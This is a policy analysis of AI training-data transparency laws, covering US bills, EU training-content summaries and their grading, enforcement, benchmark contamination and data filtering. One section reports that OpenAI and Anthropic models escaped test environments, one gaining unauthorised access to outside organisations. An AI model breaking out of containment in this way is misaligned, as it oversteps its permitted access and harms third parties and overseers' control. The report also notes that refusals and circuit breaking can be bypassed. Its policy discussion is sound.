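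The list has no item on training methods, and the word "algorithms" appears only in the statement of purpose. A developer could meet every item without revealing whether it used reinforcement learning. The closest item covers efforts to align the model with an official risk framework, a similar federal standard, or the developer's own model specification. Since these are alternatives, a developer could write about the risk framework and omit its specification. Even a developer that chose the specification would be describing how it wants the model to behave, which can differ from the behavior that the reward signal reinforced.

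The FTC might be able to close this gap when it writes the rules, because the bill requires the listed items and doesn't expressly rule out others. But the stated aim of the rules is transparency about training data, documentation, testing, data collection during use, and operations. A company could object to a question about its reward signals by arguing that training methods belong to none of these categories.

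The FTC would also decide which items developers publish and which they send only to the Commission, so the "public" labels in the table are provisional. Like SB 53, the bill would let developers comply through a system card or model card. A company that builds on another covered company's model could link to the original disclosure and report only what it had changed.

The bill exempts "fully open-source" models but doesn't define the term. If the FTC required open data and code, the exemption would cover models like Olmo 3, where outsiders can already inspect almost everything. If it accepted open weights alone, the exemption would go further than the EU's by also removing the duty to publish data sources.

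### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is closer to a federal version of SB 53. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees.

The bill's list for the release report largely repeats California's, covering the release date, languages, types of output, intended use, restrictions and risk assessments. It omits training data, training methods and compute. Developers would also have to report any "substantial modification" of a model, but the bill defines this as a significant change in how they deploy it, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. A company that retrained a model with a different reward signal and deployed it in the same way might not have to report the change.

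The bill would give auditors more information than it would give the public. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own risk framework. The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. Very large developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months. Either body might look at training records. The public would get a summary of the findings and a redacted report, which would contain details of training only where they affected the judgement on risk.

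The FRONTIER Act's effect would also depend on what happens to state laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of an earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, describes a three-year ban on state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that, according to a document from the same office, the ban would cover AB 2013, the California law that requires training-data summaries. In place of those summaries, the draft would have created a pilot project for an apparently voluntary documentation template, covering basics such as the model's name and training-data cutoff date. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state frontier laws.

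The July bill has a narrower ban. It covers state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the FRONTIER Act summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. AB 2013 should remain in force because it deals with copyright, privacy and the content of datasets. But the ban also extends to disclosures about a model's "training" where these relate to catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not require developers to publish their reward signals for safety reasons, even though the FRONTIER Act doesn't require this either. The state might have more success presenting the same rule as consumer protection, but the courts would probably have to decide.

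The July text may soon be out of date. On 19 November, Targeted News Service carried a statement from Trahan releasing a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow.

On the same day, Beyer and two other representatives, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, published an outline of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and "increased transparency from frontier labs", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement does not specify whether that includes anything about training. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further, which is the main difference from the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors are still collecting comments on the text.

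Any of these proposals that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### What developers may leave out

Under SB 53, a developer can redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Because SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their training methods, they rarely need to redact them. The trade-secret exception would matter much more in a law that did require this disclosure.

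The FRONTIER Act has a similar list and adds a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Unlike SB 53, it would require the developer to send the unredacted version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who could see whether the redactions were fair. The rules are stricter for reports by licensed verification organisations. Developers could redact only what is reasonably necessary, and federal officials or participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. The bill has no such review procedure for release reports.

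The July text is inconsistent about the annual compliance audits. One provision gives the Under Secretary only the redacted audit report, while the general rule on redactions requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with parts removed. This matters because an official who has only the redacted report can't tell what was removed.

Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act has no trade-secret exception. Developers could redact information for reasons of security, public safety or federal law, with a brief justification each time. The FTC could still shield trade secrets from the public by classing information as "sensitive" and keeping it off the public website. The bill also leaves room for vague answers. It asks for a "sufficiently detailed" summary of data sources and a "broad description" of the data's size and composition, and a company could provide the latter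 without revealing anything it regards as secret.

AB 2013 has no redaction clause either. Developers who want to protect trade secrets have to rely on the words "high-level summary". xAI considers that protection inadequate and has challenged the law in court. The EU has mostly avoided the problem by splitting the information between a public summary and a confidential file for the AI Office. Trade secrets can go in the confidential file, so the public summary contains few of them.

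### Which models count

The rules differ greatly in which developers they cover. AB 2013 has no size limit, while most of the American frontier rules depend on how much computing a developer used in training. For a typical language model, a common estimate of the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pre-training comes to 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴ operations.

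The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Olmo 3 is well above that threshold. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, ten times Olmo 3's figure. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act start at 10²⁶, a hundred times Olmo 3's. South Korea uses 10²⁶ for a separate set of safety duties. Beyer's bill lists four ways to qualify: the 10²⁶ threshold, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or high performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, civil rights or similar interests.

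SB 53 and both bills count the computing used after pre-training, which matters because developers now use a lot of it, especially for reinforcement learning. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model counts as a frontier model.

It is less clear whether the computing used to generate synthetic data counts toward the total. The AI Act's preamble includes it. The American texts mention the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major modifications, but not data generation. If a company used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to have an older model write training text and 6 × 10²⁵ to train a new model on it, the European total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. A literal reading of the American texts gives 6 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold.

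The bills also differ when one company fine-tunes another's model. Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act counts only computing "used by the entity" itself, so a start-up that adapts a very large open-weight model would not have to count the computing used to train the original. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run without specifying who carried it out. Read literally, it could make the start-up responsible for a release report on a frontier model. The start-up would not fall into the act's higher tiers, which cover large and very large developers. Large developers have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. For very large developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The EU treats a company that modifies a model as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original computing. Even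 then, the company has to document only its own changes.

A bigger problem is that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be too high. With better algorithms, a company could build a very capable model using fewer.

Suppose a company kept most of its models below that figure, even counting reinforcement learning and other later training. Those models would not be frontier models under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The company would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But both texts apply the release report requirement to individual models, so the company would not have to publish reports for the rest. It could still publish system cards for them voluntarily.

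Beyer's bill would work better here because a popular chatbot would qualify through its number of users, however efficiently its developer had trained it. Once a company qualified through one model, it would also have to report on every foundation model it provides. The EU's rules also depend less on a single compute threshold. Developers must publish the summary for any general-purpose model, and the Commission can class a model as a systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

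Legislators could lower the American thresholds as training becomes more efficient. From 2027, California's Department of Technology is to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions each year, and the FTC could adjust the figures in Beyer's bill. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary consider advances in algorithms when reviewing its thresholds, but would only allow the thresholds to rise. This is the wrong direction, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities.

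Outsiders also have trouble telling which models exceed the computing threshold, because no American law in the table requires developers to publish how much computing they used. If a researcher finds no SB 53 report for a new model, the developer may have broken the law, or the model may have been too small to need one.

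## What developers have published under the mandates

The EU's training-content summary is a good test of how developers respond to a mandate, because they all fill in the same form. California's AB 2013 has no standard form, so the summaries published under it are harder to compare.

The large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data after the EU duty took effect in August 2025. By that December, OpenAI and Google had published only very brief accounts of the data in their model cards, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

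By early December 2026, the researchers' online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency* from the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries, and each of those six companies had published at least one. But many of their answers are too vague for outsiders to use.

### How a summary gets its grades

Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Maximilian Gahntz, who leads AI policy work at the Mozilla Foundation, turned the EU template into 242 small questions. For example, the template has one field for the developer's name and contact details. An assessor checks separately whether the name is there, whether it identifies a particular organisation, whether there are contact details, and whether these are more specific than the company's general address.

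Each answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. The assessor multiplies this by a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much the information matters. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* lists the weights. The format of the date on the summary counts 1, while four questions about the list of scraped web domains count 25 each. The result is a percentage of the available points:

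$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *s* is the score for an answer and *w* is its weight. The sums leave out questions that don't apply, such as those about synthetic data when the developer used none.

Every question counts toward one of two grades. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The assessors generally assume that an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. The usefulness grade covers whether readers can access the information and understand it well enough to act on it. Letter grades run from A+ for 95% or more to F for less than 25%. The lab calls a C+, which starts at 60%, "adequate" and a D+, which starts at 40%, "inadequate".

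A developer can follow the template closely and still get a poor grade for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) covers OpenAI's summary for a model released in July. OpenAI followed the template's structure but often answered in general terms where the form encourages detail. The summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

The weights explain much of the difference. In the section on scraped data, the questions that applied to Luna are worth 383 points for transparency and 83 for usefulness. OpenAI's answer about scraped domains earned nothing, so it lost 50 points on each grade, or 13% of the transparency points and 60% of the usefulness points. OpenAI earned most of the other transparency points, for example by naming its crawler and describing how the crawler treats paywalls, but a newspaper publisher could not learn from those answers whether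 the crawler had copied its articles.

The table compares this summary with the highest- and lowest-scoring documents in the January study. Each cell gives the transparency percentage, then the usefulness percentage. A dash means no usefulness questions applied.

| Part of the summary | Apertus | GPT-5.6 Luna | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 87 / 84 | 87 / 66 | 87 / 82 |
| General information | 75 / 94 | 67 / 91 | 71 / 100 |
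| Public datasets | 100 / 100 | 51 / 8 | 4 / 0 |
| Private datasets | 100 / – | 35 / 100 | 54 / – |
| Scraped data | 100 / – | 73 / 24 | 0 / 0 |
| User data | 100 / – | 74 / 50 | 0 / – |
| Synthetic and other data | 100 / – | 93 / 71 | 9 / 0 |
| Data processing | 100 / 100 | 90 / 57 | 52 / 0 |
| Overall | 92.9 / 97.1 | 67.8 / 47.5 | 33.3 / 24.5 |
| Grades | A / A+ | C+ / D+ | D / F |

All three did well on general information, such as the model's name and the types of data. They differed most on public datasets and scraped data, which a copyright holder would check first.

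Apertus scored so highly for usefulness partly because its developers had less to explain. Usefulness questions applied in only four of its eight sections, compared with all eight for Luna. Bria AI also did well with a summary for a model trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little information. A company that scrapes the web, licenses archives, reuses customers' conversations and generates synthetic data has many more chances to lose points.

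The grades also depend on the researchers' judgement. They chose the weights, and in the January study one researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores. They counted optional parts of the template as mandatory, to reward developers who disclosed more than the minimum. A D+ therefore does not show that a company broke the law, although the lab thinks low-quality summaries may breach it.

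### Eighty summaries and 46 gaps

The 80 summaries come from 28 developers, with a quarter from Microsoft. The lab has graded 64 and is still evaluating the other 16.

Small developers of open models received the best grades for their summaries. The only summary with an A+ for both transparency and usefulness covers Baguettotron and Monad, two models from the French start-up Pleias. The summaries for Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, Luciole Base from OpenLLM France and an earlier Pleias model family all received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

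OpenAI's six graded summaries, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, all have C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, which suggests that the company answers the form similarly each time. Anthropic's eight all have C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Google's two are slightly better, with C+ for transparency and C for usefulness, and xAI's Grok 4.5 has C for both. Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 have D+ or lower for usefulness.

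In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small teams can complete the form, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing as far as effort goes, since a company that trains a frontier model has the resources to fill in a seven-page document. But small teams also have less to lose from disclosure, because much of their data is already public, while a large company may worry that a list of domains would help its competitors or a copyright holder's lawyers.

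The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it found none. Google has 14, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Veo 3.1. Anthropic has six and OpenAI has four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, both from the same family as Luna. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the summaries may exist. Developers must publish them in the same context as the model but don't have to use a central register. The lab found Luna's summary through a link on an OpenAI help page.

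IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet the lab lists four IBM models and two Writer models as lacking summaries and has found none from either company. A company can evidently publish a lot about its models without completing the EU form. Readers still can't look up the training data for IBM's Granite 4.2 in one standard place.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. Many older chatbots therefore have no summary yet and don't need one until then. Microsoft has published some early, including summaries for its 2023 models Phi-1 and Phi-2.

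### Different answers to the same questions

The template includes a question on whether a developer has signed commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. In its summary for Bria 3.2, Bria AI describes training only on licensed data. The tracker gives that summary B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No", and wrote that it enters "broad partnerships with third parties", which may include the right to display a partner's content or access to material such as archives.

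A photographer can conclude from Bria AI's answer that any of their pictures in the training data should have been licensed. If any were not, they have grounds for a complaint. The photographer cannot tell from OpenAI's answer whether any of the partnerships included a licence to train on pictures.

Answers about language differ in a similar way. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration in Poland, used an optional comments field to explain the purpose of the data for its Bielik v3 model. The data covers Polish and EU legal and administrative subjects and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, both spoken in parts of Poland. For Astra, OpenAI put "N/A" in the same field and elsewhere described the data as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". A council that needs a chatbot for Kashubian speakers could at least tell from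 SpeakLeash's answer that Bielik is worth testing.

SpeakLeash's summary for its Bielik model referred readers to separate research papers for the list of public datasets. Blankvoort and colleagues deducted points because the summary itself did not include this information. Bielik received a B+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

Microsoft's document for Phi-4 contains the least helpful of the quoted answers. Asked a yes-or-no question about whether it had used public data for training, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Phi-4 came out before August 2025, and Microsoft did not label the document as its EU summary.

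OpenAI's answers for Astra are more informative than that. OpenAI discloses that it trained Astra on users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. It hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work. It also used specialised models, some from other companies, to generate synthetic data, but it doesn't name the models. An assessor testing Astra on office tasks would want to know about the professionals' examples, because Astra may do better on similar tasks than on unfamiliar ones.

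The answers become vaguer where the template asks for names. For the most relevant scraped domains, OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, but doesn't say which releases it used. Common Crawl publishes new collections of web pages throughout the year, so a website owner can't tell which version of their site OpenAI might have used.

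OpenAI names only its own crawler, GPTBot, but gives the period of collection as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected the earliest data. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the form's field for additional comments, where it could have explained this.

Some of the vagueness comes from the template. OpenAI ticked the top size range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, which covers both 11 trillion and 100 trillion. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the template's free-text fields made summaries hard to compare, and they recommend that the AI Office make the template more structured.

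Model updates could also become harder to follow. OpenAI states that its disclosures about the types and amounts of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If it counts November's GPT-6.2 Astra as one of these releases, it may not publish a new summary for that model. Readers would then have to trust that the September disclosures are still accurate.

### Enforcement since August 2026

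During the first year, the Commission could not investigate or fine developers that failed to publish, or order them to publish, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

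Rules for using these powers took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what the rules cover, including how developers must provide technical access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts. A developer facing a possible fine can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

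The AI Office asked 30-odd companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Most of what the public knows about these questions comes from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office contacted developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Failing to publish can therefore attract the regulator's attention, but it is less clear whether a vague summary will.

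Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security and oversight. The AI Office asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. It could use the answers to compare how companies treat their evaluators. Virkkunen said that not every developer received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

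A company that ignores a request will receive another, and the Commission can fine it if it still doesn't answer. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. A business can use that channel if it can't get the documentation it needs from its supplier.

Checking what developers publish will require staff. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

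### The requests about escaped agents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies before its new powers began (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

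OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests went out in October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. The companies had chosen what to disclose voluntarily, and the AI Office could then use its legal power to ask for what was missing.

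The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, and legal experts told journalists in October that both breaches happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A broad exemption would make it harder for the AI Office to investigate accidents during development, even though developers are supposed to discover such risks during testing.

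On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only requested information so far and was assessing the replies.

The public has learned very little about training from these requests. The topics Virkkunen has described are copyright, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, not training methods or design decisions. The replies are confidential.

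The summaries are the main public result of the EU mandate so far, and the threat of fines probably helped to produce them. In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues still knew of no summary from a leading developer. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Luna is dated 23 July, ten days before the Commission's powers began.

There is less sign that enforcement has made the answers more detailed. OpenAI's Astra summary, dated 2 September, nine days after the first formal requests, received the same grades as the Luna summary. That was probably too soon for the requests to change much, so the summaries for models released in 2027 will be a better test.

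## What reports on training data let an assessor do

An assessor can do far more with training data than with a description of it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides data transparency into five levels, from a written description to a full copy of the data, and identifies the lowest level needed for each common aim, such as protecting privacy or copyright. Current laws on training data mostly require only descriptions, which are too general for several of those aims.

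### From a description to the full data

| Level | What the developer provides | What an assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | Size, sources, filters, and whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material | Find out whether the developer used personal data at all, or tried to remove test questions |
| Description of the supply chain | Collection dates, consent, licences, vendors, and the pay of data workers | Look for unlicensed sources or poor working conditions |
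| Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a particular document is in the data | Find out whether the developer used a particular book, personal web page or test question |
| Samples | Part of the data, or the prompts that generated it | Estimate how well the data represents a group of people |
| Full access | All the data for one or more stages of training | Measure representation directly and search for anything |

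How much detail a report needs depends on who is using it. A shopper who wants to avoid models trained on personal data needs only an honest description of the data. A woman who wants to know whether a model learned from her old blog needs a membership query, which checks whether a particular text is in the data, because almost every large model was probably trained on some personal information. A novelist needs one too, because licensing information could show that the developer bought books from a publisher, but not whether hers was one of them.

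Assessing bias takes more data. Suppose an assessor wants to know how much of a training set is in Welsh, and the true share is 2%. A random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about 200 Welsh ones, and the estimate would usually be within 0.3 percentage points of the true share. This works only if the sample is random, because a developer that picks the documents itself can make the data look more balanced than it is.

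Even full access to the training data doesn't show whether the finished model is biased. As Shen and colleagues point out, a developer can give extra weight to underrepresented groups during training, so a model trained on unbalanced data may still treat people fairly. A model can also be biased despite balanced training data. An assessor therefore still has to test the model, and can use the data to decide which groups to test it on.

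### The specification gap

Shen and colleagues call the mismatch between a law's aims and the disclosures it requires a "specification gap". Their main example is California's AB 2013. Legislators wanted the bill to help people make informed purchases, and one committee also hoped it would reduce bias and ease privacy and copyright problems. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to judge workers, and it believed those workers should know what data the AI was trained on. After opponents objected to vague terms and weak protection for trade secrets, legislators changed the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary".

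The documents companies posted under the law are very general. OpenAI's document repeats the broad categories from its older system cards. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, acknowledging that the data may include copyrighted material. A worker whose employer uses one of these models to screen job applicants can't learn from either document whether the developer used her personal data.

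The EU's template comes closer because it requires developers to list the web domains they scraped most heavily. A large newspaper could find its domain there, but it wouldn't learn which of its articles remained after filtering. A small blog probably wouldn't be on the list. According to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires developers to answer membership queries.

Searching data on this scale is feasible. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a public search engine for 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. Building the index took 50 days on a single server, and most searches take seconds. Because the tool finds only exact matches, the team cut each test question or reading passage into overlapping 50-character strings and counted it as "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the text.

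OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl but not which releases OpenAI used, and their results show why that matters. For SQuAD, a reading test, 2.7% of the passages were dirty in one of the 2025 releases and 33% in another. An assessor who knows only that a developer used Common Crawl can't tell which figure is relevant. Knowing the release would still leave some doubt, because the developer may have filtered out the pages that contained the test.

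### Correcting a test score

With the right disclosure about train-test overlap, an assessor can correct a published score. Take a model that answers 75% of a test's 500 questions correctly. The developer discloses that 100 of the questions were in the training data. The model got 95% of those right, but only 70% of the other 400:

$$\frac{100 \times 0.95 + 400 \times 0.70}{500} = 0.75$$

If the assessor drops the 100 leaked questions, the score falls to 70%, so the reported figure was five points too high. In general,

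$$\text{overstatement} = p\,(s_{\text{leaked}} - s_{\text{clean}})$$

where *p* is the share of questions that leaked and each *s* is the score on one group of questions. Here that is 0.2 × 25 points, or five points.

The assessor needs a list of the leaked questions and the model's result on every question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists such question-by-question labels as the requirement for calculating an "estimated performance gain" from leaked questions. If the developer won't publish the list, the assessor could build it by submitting a membership query for each of the 500 questions.

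If the developer reveals only that 100 questions leaked, the assessor can only estimate the clean score, because they know that the model answered 375 questions correctly but not which ones. If the model got all 100 leaked questions right, it got 275 of the other 400 right, or about 69%. If the leak made no difference, the clean score is still 75%. The true figure is probably between the two. The assessor can't correct the score at all if the developer says only that it "removed test questions from the training data".

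The calculation also assumes that the leaked questions were no easier than the rest. People may well copy old, easy questions around the web most often. To check, the assessor could give the same test to a similar model that never saw the leaked questions. If that model scored 80% on the 100 leaked questions and 70% on the others, the leak would explain only 15 of the 25 points, and the reported score would be three points too high.

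### Overlap in real models

Wan and colleagues found that no company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and test data, so outsiders have mostly had to study this overlap in open models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of one such model, Olmo 3, for the 1,000 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test. They found at least 49.5% of the puzzles word for word in the reinforcement learning data.

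The Olmo team had published the model's score after each stage of post-training. The score rose from 18% to 28.4% in a stage whose training data contained none of the puzzles, then to 32.9% in the stage whose data did. Spiesberger and colleagues think the last 4.5 points probably came from training on the test. If so, and if all of that gain was on the leaked puzzles, the model's score on those rose by about nine points. Nobody can be sure of the cause without results for each puzzle, since reinforcement learning might have improved the model's logic anyway.

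The Olmo team has since fixed the data. It had checked for overlap before release and described its method, but it missed this leak. Outsiders found it only because they could search the data. Shen and colleagues list a description of data processing as the minimum disclosure needed to assure others that a test hasn't leaked. The ZebraLogic case suggests that this minimum is too low, because a test can leak even when the description is honest.

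An assessor can't deduct a standard amount from a score when test questions leak into the training data, because the effect varies so much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions overlapped with the training data. The developers had checked their other sources but not the source of these questions, which they assumed they were using only for testing. Removing the overlapping questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model. By contrast, *IronLLM* (2026) reports that most scores moved by less than 2.5 points on cleaned versions of its tests, and a few rose slightly.

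The variation is partly due to how many copies of a test the training data contains. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers added copies of a mathematics test to pre-training data. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the score, while around 100 raised it close to the maximum. A useful disclosure would therefore include how often each question appeared and at which stage of training.

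### When the test questions have been reworded

Leaving out the leaked questions works well if the model has only memorised them. That seems to have happened with the copied mathematics test, because the gains disappeared when the researchers altered the questions. But a model can also learn from a reworded question, and then this correction can fail.

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that set essentially the same task as a test question in different words or code. They used a model to represent each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers, then had an AI judge examine the closest matches. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all the post-training data they studied. Every problem in MBPP, a basic programming test, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder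 one. The filters developers normally use would have caught very few of them. The best single method removed 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP.

They then trained Olmo 3 on half of the murder mysteries in a reasoning test called MuSR. Its score rose from about 66% to 88% on the mysteries it had seen, and to 87% on the ones it hadn't. The training had added more than 20 points to both halves, but an assessor using the formula above would find a gap of less than one point between them and conclude that the leak hardly mattered. Training on reworded versions of the mysteries had much the same effect. When the team mixed reworded mysteries into the training data at a rate they considered realistic, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than comparison versions trained without them, although part of Olmo 3's gap arose because its comparison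 version got worse.

Whether a score like this is too high depends on what the reader uses it for. Someone who wants a model to solve MuSR-style mysteries might not care how it learned to, but the score would mislead anyone who took it as evidence of general reasoning. Olmo 3's results on a different set of detective puzzles didn't improve, which is weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because the model was close to guessing on those puzzles. In programming, training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the score on a separate test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like a real gain in skill.

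An assessor with full access to the training data can search it for reworded test questions. Without that access, an assessor can give the model a newer test of the same ability and check whether it still scores high.

### Whether a skill is missing or only refused

Information about what a developer removed from the training data can be as useful as information about what it kept. If a model gives no useful answer when asked how to make a virus more infectious, the developer may have filtered the subject out of the data, or the model may be able to answer but have been trained to refuse. The difference matters because users keep finding ways around refusals, and anyone with the weights can remove them with further training.

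*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design but different data. The strong filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A gentler version used a second model in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed, and it removed about 5%. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%.

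The team tested the filtered models with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but whose correct answers indicate knowledge relevant to weapons. They had to choose the questions carefully, because a model could score 46% on the original test just by picking the longest answer. On a version that didn't list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

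The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with "circuit breaking", a safeguard added after training that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but not the effects of filtering. So a company that adapts an open model to its own documents could remove circuit breaking by accident.

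However, filtering has a large weakness. When the team included a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer the questions. A model with web search might find the same information itself.

A report that explains the safeguard would help an assessor choose tests. If the developer relied on refusals, the assessor should try to get around them. If it filtered the training data, the assessor should supply the missing documents or connect the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that some leading developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

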